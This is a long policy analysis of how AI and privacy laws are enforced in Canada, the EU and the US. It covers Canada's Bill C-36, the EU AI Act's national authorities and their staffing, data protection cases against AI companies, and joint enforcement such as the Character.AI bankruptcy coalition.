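Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, has called for a separate AI law. Privacy law governs personal information, whereas an AI law could also require developers to test for discrimination or keep records of how a model performs. Such a law would make the biggest difference to people dealing with private businesses, which the 2025 rules do not cover. But Quebec's experience suggests a new law would add little oversight unless Alberta also paid for staff to enforce it.

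### Bill C-36 and a new federal regulator

The federal government's latest attempt to strengthen its powers is Bill C-36, which AI minister Evan Solomon introduced on 15 June 2026. It would replace the private-sector part of the current federal act, which is more than 25 years old (Government of Canada, 2026). The law firm Fasken (2026) counts it as the third attempt in six years. The first two bills lapsed, and the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed with the second.

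Bill C-36 would require companies to explain some uses of automated decision systems, though it contains no separate AI statute. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* reports that the duty would apply to predictions, recommendations and decisions that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on someone. Companies would also have to describe these systems in general terms in their privacy policies. Having an employee approve the software's recommendation would not by itself exempt a lender from the duty to explain, although it might in Quebec.

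The federal regulator would gain the power to issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue. For certain offences, the maximum would be $25 million or 5%, according to Gowling WLG. Both percentages are higher than Quebec's.

The bill would give these powers to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission rather than to the Privacy Commissioner. The new commission would also oversee online safety. According to IAPP's *Canada's Bill C-36 introduces privacy reforms, enforcement changes*, the Privacy Commissioner's office would keep its authority over the federal government but hand private-sector complaints and investigations to the commission.

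Experts are divided over the change, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026). A combined regulator could use the same engineers for privacy and online safety cases, which would make sense when both involve one company's algorithms. The main objection is that the new commission would be less independent. The Privacy Commissioner reports directly to Parliament, whereas the commission would answer to the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting investment, according to the campaign group OpenMedia in *Fix Bill C-36* (2026). Critics raised a similar concern about the AI commissioner in the earlier failed bill.

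C-36 would help the rejected applicant at the Ontario warehouse only if it covered ordinary private employers, which seems unlikely because employment falls mostly under provincial authority. The bill would do more for people dealing with lenders, insurers and online companies, particularly in provinces that now depend on the federal commissioner.

The bill is also a long way from taking effect. On 19 September 2026, whether it would pass still depended on the autumn session of Parliament, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*. Officials expect that setting up the commission could take up to 18 months after the bill becomes law, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"*. The existing act and commissioner would stay in place during the transition. Michael Geist, a law professor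 at the University of Ottawa, estimates the new law will not apply until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

If Geist is right, the federal commissioner will go several more years without the power to order changes at companies under investigation. The office may also find it harder to recruit and keep investigators for private-sector cases it expects to give up. Parliament could reduce this risk by letting the existing commissioner issue orders until the new commission is ready.

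## EU member states: authorities, staff and cases

Unlike Canada, the EU has a general law on AI, the AI Act, and each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name authorities to enforce it. Only nine of the 27 had finished doing so by June 2026. The Act's rules on hiring software and other high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so there are hardly any AI Act cases to judge these authorities by. Data protection authorities have been bringing cases about AI for several years, and their record is the best evidence of what national regulators can do.

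### What Article 70 requires

Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems before they go on sale. One market surveillance authority must also be the country's single point of contact for the public and other governments.

The European Commission's *Article 70* page gives the AI Act's staffing requirements as amended in July 2026. Authorities must have enough people "permanently available" who understand AI technologies and data in depth. Staff must also understand data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. An authority that hired a consultant for each case would struggle to meet these requirements. But the Act sets no minimum number of staff, so a government can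 decide that three people are enough.

States must review these needs every year. Every two years they must also report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff, and assess whether both are adequate. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025 and the next are due in August 2027. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state and can make recommendations. The governments that fund the authorities therefore also judge whether the funding is sufficient. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish these assessments.

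The first reports may also be hard to compare. In its June 2025 letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asked governments for detailed legal information about each authority's powers, but it requested the report on resources in a single sentence and set no categories. One state could count everyone at its telecoms regulator and another only the engineers who work on AI.

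### How many states have named their authorities?

A week before the deadline, 13 states had not announced any authority, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the position on 23 July 2025. In September ECO's *Portugal is not alone* counted only seven countries that had appointed a regulator. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risks, gave this picture on 17 June 2026:

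| Progress | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Both required authorities named | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| A bill, an announcement or one authority | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither authority named | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

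Germany has since joined the states with both authorities. Schäfer reports in *Bundesnetzagentur* that its implementing law came into force on 29 July 2026. If nothing else has changed, ten states now have both authorities, eleven have partial arrangements and six have neither. The position in late 2026 may well be better, because the lower house of Poland's parliament passed its law on 11 June and Greece expected to have a draft that month.

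The European Commission's list of contact points lags behind national law. The April 2026 version of its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed only eight, and marked those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting a final national decision. It had no entry for Finland, whose law had been in force since January.

All 27 states have named the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. Hungary and Latvia each have one on the Commission's list, while Belgium, Germany and Spain each have 20. This was easier, since governments only had to list existing bodies. Being listed is very little evidence that a body has anyone who can read a high-risk system's technical file.

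*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* gives three reasons for the delays. In France, regulators and ministries reportedly spent months settling who would get which powers. Luxembourg's government had sent its bill to parliament months before the deadline, but parliament had not finished considering it. Germany held an early election. A shortage of AI specialists is not among these reasons, but states will still have to find specialists after they settle their political disputes.

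The Commission can open a formal infringement procedure against a member state that is late, but in the meantime the public may have nowhere to complain. The AI Act's bans on the most harmful practices have applied since February 2025. While Germany's law was still a draft, the German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch objected that nobody there could enforce the bans effectively because no authority existed to take complaints.

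### What Denmark has and what it lacks

Sources disagree about whether Denmark has finished naming its authorities. The Future of Life Institute says it has, because a law that took effect on 2 August 2025 named three market surveillance authorities: the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the body that runs the courts. The Agency for Digital Government is also the notifying authority and the point of contact.

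A year later, the responsible ministry said work on appointing Danish supervisors was still under way, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government had introduced a bill to set up supervision, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. The ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

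The most likely explanation is that the 2025 law covers only part of the AI Act. When it took effect, the main rules already in force for AI systems were the bans. The duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot began to apply on 2 August 2026. The lapsed bill would have decided who enforces them. So although Denmark has named authorities backed by law, in August 2026 it had no supervisor for the new transparency duties. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

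Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry was also unhappy. He said companies cannot put off complying until the next parliamentary year and need an authority to advise them on the rules.

As Denmark shows, a government can name both of the authorities that Article 70 requires and still leave some of the Act's duties without an enforcer. The table therefore makes some of the states in its first row look more ready to enforce the Act than they are.

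### Five ways to divide the work

The AI Act lets each member state design its own oversight arrangements. The table shows these arrangements as of June 2026, except Germany's, which are as of July.

| State | Who leads | Who else supervises | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | A dedicated AI agency, founded in 2023 | Sector authorities | Agency exists; implementing law still a draft |
| Germany | The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways | Financial, product-safety and regional authorities | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
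| Ireland | A minister, until a new National AI Office takes over as coordinator | 15 existing bodies | In force since 2025; office due by 2 August 2026 |
| Netherlands | The data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate, jointly | Eight other sector authorities | Draft law of April 2026 |
| Italy | The National Cybersecurity Agency | The Agency for Digital Italy, as notifying authority | Law in force since 10 October 2025 |

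Ireland announced its 15 bodies in September 2025, and its government said the country was one of the few fully ready to enforce the rules (Euronews, 2025). That was a fair claim legally, since each body had its powers, but the office meant to coordinate them did not yet exist.

Most governments have built on regulators they already had. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) mapped 30 countries (the EU's 27, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and classified 67% as spreading enforcement across existing sector authorities and about 27% as concentrating it in one main body. The distinction is not always clear, however. Cabas Arráiz counts the Netherlands as concentrated, although its draft law shares the work among ten authorities.

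Counts of the authorities also vary widely. Cabas Arráiz found 41 market surveillance authorities. If that includes all 15 of Ireland's, only 26 remain for the other 29 countries, which seems too few given that Finland alone has appointed several. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, apparently includes the many offices that already check products of every kind. An office that has inspected toys for decades may now be legally responsible for toys that contain AI, without having gained any staff who understand the AI.

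### What Germany expects to spend

Germany's government published a detailed estimate of the staff it needs. Its bill of March 2026, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), gives the Bundesnetzagentur 33.2 posts for specialist work and 9.8 for support functions. Other federal bodies would also need specialists:

| Federal body | New specialist posts |
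|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 33.2 |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 |
| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 |

The data protection commissioner would get about €1.0 million a year for new work under the Act. The financial regulator's costs fall under separate rules.

An earlier draft by the economics and justice ministries, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, would have given the Bundesnetzagentur 129 posts by 2027, 99.7 of them specialist and 29.3 support. The later bill cut the total to 43, a third of that number, and reduced the yearly cost of the posts, including equipment and overheads, from about €17.0 million to €6.2 million.

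Part of the cut may be sensible, since nobody knew how many complaints the agency would receive, and the government promised an evaluation that could lead to more posts. But the work of enforcing the AI Act had not fallen by two-thirds between the two drafts. The first estimate was also more cautious about timing, because it would have added staff in three steps as each set of duties began to apply.

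Even the smaller figure is high compared with some American offices. Colorado funded 0.4 of a position to write the rules for its AI act and no positions to enforce them. Germany has about 14 times Colorado's population, but the 33.2 specialist posts at just one of its agencies are 83 times what Colorado funded.

Some of these specialists will not investigate companies, because the Bundesnetzagentur must also promote innovation and run a sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies can test new systems. The bill allows another €6.3 million a year for running costs, mainly for the sandbox, computer systems and a link to the EU's database of high-risk systems. It classifies posts by civil service grade, so it does not show how many will go to engineers and how many to lawyers. The posts for most of these bodies depend on later budget negotiations.

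Germany's federal government estimated that carrying out the Act would cost about €49.0 million a year, of which the states (Länder) and their municipalities would bear €33.1 million, or 68%. Germany is a federation, so a member state's capacity can depend on a third level of government with its own budgets.

### Are these authorities independent?

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias. Hungary has made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement if the minister also wants to attract AI companies. Ireland's point of contact was also a minister, but separate bodies supervise AI there.

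Italy's choice of the National Cybersecurity Agency and the Agency for Digital Italy as its AI authorities is disputed. The prime minister's office oversees both agencies. Supporters can point to the cybersecurity agency's technical staff. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked parliament and the government for the role in 2024, arguing that it already had the independence the AI Act requires.

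The objection is strongest for AI that the police, border guards and courts use. For these uses, the AI Act requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or a body set up under the same conditions. In a June 2025 letter, the Commission asked each government to show the legal basis on which its chosen authority met this requirement. A security agency that works closely with other parts of the state will find it harder to meet than a regulator whose members the government cannot instruct.

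Germany's bill sets up an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur for such systems, but makes an exception for federal tax authorities. If the agency suspects one of breaking the AI Act, it may use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If they don't agree by the deadline, the ministry takes over the case. A taxpayer wrongly flagged by an algorithm could then have to rely on the ministry that runs the tax administration to enforce the Act.

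### Why there are so few AI Act cases

EU legislators delayed most of the work these authorities will do. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules on hiring software and other stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and those on high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

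Until then, national authorities mainly have the bans and the transparency duties to enforce. A company that breaches the transparency duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had extra time, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. A new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on the same day.

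The lack of AI Act fines so far is therefore no evidence that national authorities are weak. The delay gives governments time to recruit, but it also removes some of the pressure to do so, since a finance ministry can easily put off funding posts for rules that do not yet apply.

### What data protection authorities have done about AI

Every member state has an independent data protection authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The authority can order a company to stop using personal data and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike Canada's federal privacy commissioner, it does not need a court to make its findings binding.

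The rejected warehouse applicant can already use the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An employer whose recruiters simply follow a tool's ranking would therefore struggle to argue that a human made the decision, though that argument would be easier to make under Quebec's law.

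Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has been unusually active. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used data and letting people object to their data being used for training. No authority in the United States or Canada had acted against a leading chatbot so quickly.

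In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, finding among other things that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis and had no adequate age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Three years of work ended without a penalty, although OpenAI had made its changes long before the court ruled.

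The Garante also acted against Replika, a chatbot that poses as a friend or partner. In February 2023 it ordered the American company that runs the app to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million, and the company still did not have an effective age check. The investigators needed to read the company's policies and try to sign up as a child, which takes care and patience but very little knowledge of how language models work.

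In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. Within days of its first questions, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, but the ban did not get them to cooperate. Italy's competition authority, which had no special law on AI, used its consumer protection powers to investigate whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings.

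Clearview AI, the American company that Canadian commissioners ordered to stop collecting images of faces, has been harder to bring into compliance. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024 for building its database without a legal basis, and threatened up to €5.1 million more if it did not stop. Clearview did not object in time to challenge the fine, but maintained that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unlawful.

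Italy, Greece and France had each already fined Clearview €20 million, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied. The four countries' penalties come to about €96 million. Despite them, Clearview does not accept that EU law applies to it, and another fine would put little pressure on a company with no European assets. The Dutch authority therefore said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

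The case closest to a hiring tool concerns Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo. Its software scored couriers and used the scores to decide who could choose the best shifts. In 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Investigators found that the company had not properly explained the system to its couriers, could not show that the results were accurate and fair, and gave couriers no adequate way to contest a decision. The Garante ordered it to check its algorithms regularly for errors and discriminatory effects.

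This case came much closer to examining an algorithm than the ChatGPT or Replika cases did, because investigators had to establish what went into a score and what consequences it had. They left the statistical testing to the company, which was sensible for an office with few technical staff, but someone still has to check that the company does the testing.

A Foodinho courier died in a road accident in Florence in 2022, and the company then sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account. The Garante deserves credit for opening a new investigation, though it did so after the death made the news. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers, including through automated decisions and facial recognition. Three years after the first order, the company was still breaking the law in some of the same ways.

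These cases show that the authorities are willing to act, have strong legal powers and can stop a service within days. They are much weaker evidence of technical expertise, because the Garante and its Dutch counterpart based their findings mostly on documents, notices and the companies' own accounts of their systems. The FTC and the state attorneys general have worked in much the same way in the United States.

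### The people behind these cases

Data protection authorities have few AI specialists. France's CNIL, one of the larger authorities, set up an AI department in January 2023 with five people, a mix of lawyers and engineers. The Dutch government gave its authority an extra €1 million in 2023 to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, and planned to raise this to €3.6 million a year by 2026. That money is mainly for identifying risks and coordinating other regulators, and would cover little of the cost of a lawsuit against a large developer.

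The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 people from data protection authorities in all 27 states for a 2024 report. Many said they were short of staff and that complaints took time they wanted to spend on investigations of their own. They also found it hard to recruit technical experts, because companies pay more.

The extra €1.0 million a year that Germany gives its federal data protection commissioner is for new duties under the AI Act, not the existing workload. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, some states have given their data protection authorities no role in AI Act supervision. Those authorities keep their GDPR powers, but their experience may be wasted. Italy has given the leading role to a different agency from the one that investigated ChatGPT, Replika, DeepSeek and Foodinho.

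### Can existing regulators absorb the work?

Governments have good reason to rely on existing regulators. A medicines agency knows how doctors use devices, and a financial supervisor already inspects banks' models and can demand their records. A new agency would need years to learn what these regulators know. The German state of Hessen, commenting on a draft of the German law, called the choice of existing regulators understandable because it uses their sector expertise and lets companies keep their familiar contacts.

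Hessen added, however, that checking the safety of products with AI components would be technically challenging for those same authorities. The federal government's estimates support this. It does not expect existing offices to absorb the work with their current resources, and estimates that the Länder will spend an extra €33.1 million a year on it and that the occupational safety institute will need five more people.

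Dividing enforcement among many bodies also leaves each with few specialists. Suppose Ireland could hire 12 people able to test an AI system. If each of its 15 authorities wanted one, three would go without, and none would have a second person to check the first's work. In one office, the same 12 could form three teams of four and lend each team to whichever regulator had a difficult case.

Sector knowledge also can't help oversight where no regulator has it. Under the German bill, the Bundesnetzagentur would by default oversee private employers' hiring tools. The agency has long experience with telephone networks and electricity prices, but not with recruitment. The bill also provides for a central complaints office, so job applicants would have an obvious place to complain, but the staff handling their cases would have to learn about hiring discrimination from labour inspectors or equality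 bodies.

A shared pool of experts is the best answer to these problems. Ireland's planned AI office could serve as one, and Germany's law provides for a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. National authorities can also call on the EU's scientific panel, but the panel will have at most 60 members, about two for each member state, and it also has to help the EU AI Office. That office is short of specialists too, with only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

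In most cases, then, a regional inspector in Germany who cannot judge an AI product will have to ask the Bundesnetzagentur. Its 33.2 specialists will answer these requests while also handling complaints, running the sandbox and conducting their own investigations of companies.

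## Whether many small regulators add up to a strong one

A hypothetical example shows why regional inspectors so often have to borrow experts. Suppose testing an AI system takes a team of five specialists, and governments can hire 100. A single body with all 100 can run 20 investigations at once. If 27 bodies share them as evenly as possible, 19 get four specialists, eight get three, and none has a full team.

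In another invented example, dividing authority makes action more likely. Suppose 50 offices could each take up a case against the same hiring tool, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. If they choose independently, the chance that all 50 decline is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 92%, compared with 5% for a single office.

Both sums are misleading because specialists can work for an office that does not employ them, but sharing them takes time. If the 27 bodies lent their staff freely, they could form 20 teams. If meetings, travel and legal agreements took up a fifth of everyone's time, they would have the equivalent of 16 full-time teams.

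Offices also don't choose independently, because they read the same news and lack the same data. Suppose there is a 50% chance that evidence against the tool comes out. If it does, each office has a 10% chance of acting, and if it doesn't, none acts. Each office's overall chance of acting is still 5%, but the chance that at least one acts falls from 92%, if they chose independently, to about 50%.

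The office that decides to act may not have a team of specialists. Fifty offices are therefore much more useful if they can share specialists and evidence with whichever one takes the case. The table shows how far five existing arrangements allow this.

| Arrangement | Staff | Evidence | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state privacy consortium | Members share technical and legal expertise | Members may coordinate investigations | Each regulator decides under its own law |
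| US multistate action | Offices divide the work | Participants share what they find | Each state chooses whether to join and whether to settle |
| Canadian joint investigation | Four offices work together | One set of evidence and one report | Each office reaches its own finding |
| EU data protection law | A lead authority investigates | The lead authority consults the others on a draft | The lead authority decides, but the others can outvote it |
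| EU AI Act | Outside experts advise authorities on request | Authorities notify one another of faulty systems | One authority's decision can spread to the whole EU |

### A consortium of state privacy regulators

Eight regulators from seven American states founded the Consortium of Privacy Regulators in April 2025, as the California Privacy Protection Agency's *State Regulators Form Bipartisan Consortium to Collaborate on Privacy Issues* (2025) announced. Their memorandum commits them to regular meetings, shared enforcement priorities and coordinated investigations. They can also share technical and legal expertise under it, according to Skadden's *Eight-State Consortium of Privacy Regulators Marks Shift Toward Coordinated Enforcement* (2025). Vermont became the twelfth member in August 2026. CalPrivacy's *State Collaboration Continues Growing as Vermont Joins Consortium of Privacy Regulators*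 (2026) explains that the members can cooperate because their laws give people similar rights, such as the right to delete their data or stop companies from selling it.

Five of the six states known to have been recruiting privacy technologists in 2025 now belong to the consortium. An investigator in New Hampshire could therefore ask one of those states how to examine a company's systems. But a state with a single technologist and a full caseload may have nobody to lend. Texas, the sixth, was not a founding member, as Paul Hastings' *States Form Consortium to Coordinate on Privacy Regulations* noted, and was not on the list of members in August 2026.

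Outsiders can see little of what the members do together. *States Hint at Growing Online, AI Enforcement* (Coyer, 2026) reports that officials from four member states told a conference in April 2026 that they had been "very busy" with investigations and other enforcement work that is not public. In September 2025, CalPrivacy and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint check on businesses that ignore people's requests to opt out of data sales. When Vermont joined, CalPrivacy listed its own recent cases, including a $12.75 million penalty against General Motors that it won with California's attorney general and district attorneys. It brought none of the listed cases jointly with another state. The consortium probably spreads knowledge, but there is hardly any public evidence yet that it helps small offices finish difficult cases.

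### Forty-two attorneys general and one bankrupt company

State attorneys general have a longer record of working together. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023* defines a multistate action as two or more states voluntarily cooperating on a matter of common interest. A few offices usually form an executive committee to lead the investigation and negotiations. Brian Frosh, then Maryland's attorney general, called these actions a "force multiplier" for offices with limited resources, according to Kelley Drye's *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates* (2022).

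Mondaq's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process* reports complaints that the committees sometimes divide settlement money unfairly. An office that expects a small share has less reason to contribute staff.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI tested how much such a coalition can achieve in a few weeks. The company runs chatbots that play characters, and users have told these chatbots about eating disorders, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that, according to the states, the sale would include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The states objected that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

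The states could move quickly because some of them were already investigating Character.AI. Illinois and several others had started after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide and had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general notified the court of their concerns. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that their national association supplied bankruptcy lawyers, so no state had to find its own. The coalition later grew to 41 states and the District of Columbia. It did not include Texas or Massachusetts, which have both settled AI cases of their own.

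The coalition achieved little at first. The states had set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. On 30 October the judge indicated that he would overrule their objections to the rules for the sale, and the draft contract that the company filed on 5 November contained none of the conditions (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

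The states had more success with their request for a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on the sale of personal data. The judge initially only encouraged the company to consider one but later ordered the appointment, which Giella credits to the coalition's urging. However, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, had also asked for an ombudsman, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the states would have succeeded alone.

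On 2 December the company named a winning bidder, which offered more than $32 million for the platform. The company promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The buyer will receive adults' chat histories so that adults can keep using the platform. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

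The protection for minors matches one of the states' main concerns, though the ombudsman's involvement and the buyer's fear of lawsuits may also have contributed to it. The case is fairly good evidence that many offices can share lawyers and bargain together at short notice, but not that they can pool technical skills, because the dispute was about the terms of a sale and didn't require anyone to test a chatbot.

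### Joint investigations in Canada

Canada's federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta privacy commissioners have gone further by jointly investigating companies. They examined TikTok from February 2023 to September 2025. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of TikTok Pte. Ltd* (2025) reports that TikTok bans children under 13, or under 14 in Quebec, but usually checked new users' ages only by asking for a date of birth. It removed about 500,000 underage Canadian users a year, but had often already used their data to target advertisements at them. The company had better tools for estimating age but used them for other business purposes.

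TikTok generally disagreed with the findings but promised three new age checks, tight limits on advertising to people under 18, and monthly progress updates until it had done everything it agreed to. The offices accepted these promises and imposed no fine.

The investigation of ChatGPT was closer to a test of AI expertise. The federal commissioner opened a case in April 2023 after a complaint, and replaced it with a joint investigation a month later. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that the four offices wanted to combine their expertise and avoid duplicating work. Investigators interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco and Canada. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the federal office's laboratory.

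The investigators used the chatbot as a member of the public would, so the tests needed patience more than advanced technical skill. They found the warning about mistakes in small grey type at the bottom of the page. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and confirmed the link when asked.

OpenAI's own evaluations had found GPT-4 between 70% and 80% accurate on average, depending on the subject, and GPT-3.5 about 19 percentage points less accurate. But after persistent questions, the company confirmed that it had never assessed the general accuracy of what these models told users about individual people.

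Sharing one laboratory and one set of interviews clearly helped the four offices. Quebec's regulator, which has four full-time investigators, could hardly have run such a case alone. Each office still made its own decision because it had to apply its own law. The table is based on the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*.

| Office | Outcome for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Federal | Complaint justified; resolved if OpenAI keeps its promises |
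| British Columbia | Complaint justified and unresolved, because models trained on scraped data break its consent rules |
| Alberta | Same as British Columbia |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent; no findings on openness or accuracy |

OpenAI argued that the British Columbia and federal commissioners could not both have jurisdiction. The commissioners rejected this, but by working together they had given the company an extra legal argument.

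The findings came out on 6 May 2026, three years after the joint case began. By then OpenAI had retired the models in question and started filtering personal information out of training data. It promised further changes within six months and quarterly reports until it had made them all. People outside Canada probably benefit from the filter too, since it changes how the company trains its models, although Canada was not the only country pressing OpenAI on privacy.

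The same four offices finished their investigation of Clearview AI in about a year, so cooperation alone does not explain the delay. Italy, acting alone, got OpenAI to make changes within weeks, though a court overturned the fine it later imposed.

### One lead authority for each company in the EU

EU data protection law gives the main responsibility for a company that operates across borders to the national authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Someone in Spain can complain to the Spanish authority, but if the company is based in Dublin, the Irish authority leads the investigation. It then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which every national authority sits, settles the dispute by vote, and the lead authority must follow the result.

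The lead-authority system avoids much duplicated work. Clearview AI has no lead authority because it has no EU establishment, so the Dutch, Italian, Greek and French authorities each had to pursue it separately. A company without an EU base can also face much faster action. OpenAI had none in March 2023, so the Italian authority could act against ChatGPT on its own. After OpenAI set up its European base in Ireland, the Italian authority passed its file to the Irish authority to deal with any continuing violations.

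The disadvantage is that everyone depends on the lead authority. Many of the largest American technology companies have their EU base in Ireland, and critics have long accused its regulator of being slow and lenient. In December 2018 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later it proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Other authorities objected, the board required a higher fine, and the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021. The Irish authority had not planned to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but in 2023 the board required it to, and it fined the company €1.2 billion.

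In both cases the other authorities corrected a lenient decision, but they could act only after the Irish authority had produced a draft, so this check does much less to prevent delay. New procedural rules, which Marcelin mentions as part of the cooperation system, address delay. From April 2027, a lead authority will generally have 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more in the most complex cases. A difficult case could still last more than two years before any dispute reaches the board.

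Even so, the EU system has produced penalties that Canada's has not. Ireland fined TikTok €345 million in 2023 over its treatment of children's data, after an inquiry of about two years. TikTok was appealing the fine when the Canadian commissioners published findings on similar problems and imposed no fine.

### The AI Act's board and expert panel

The AI Act has no lead authority of this kind for the systems that member states supervise. The European AI Board consists of member states' representatives, with the AI Office and the EU's data protection supervisor as observers, but Marcelin describes its role as advisory. Unlike the data protection board, it cannot overrule a national authority that is too lenient.

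The scientific panel could help more with the shortage of specialists, but the Act allows the Commission to charge member states for the panel's advice. The authorities that most need this help may therefore be least able to afford it.

The Act's most powerful form of pooling is that one national authority's decision can take effect across the EU. An authority that finds a dangerous or non-compliant system can restrict it if the company does not fix the fault, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the other states must restrict the system too. Otherwise, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified.

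One capable authority could use this procedure to protect people in all 27 EU countries from a faulty hiring tool. No American state can do the same for the rest of the country without the company's agreement or a court's help. But nobody can know how often authorities will use the procedure until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply. It also works less well against an employer that uses a lawful tool badly, because the fault may exist in only one workplace.

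### Sharing confidential safety reports

Some information about AI reaches only one government. From 1 January 2027, developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). If a report describes a weakness that affects users everywhere, officials in Ohio or Oregon may not hear of it.

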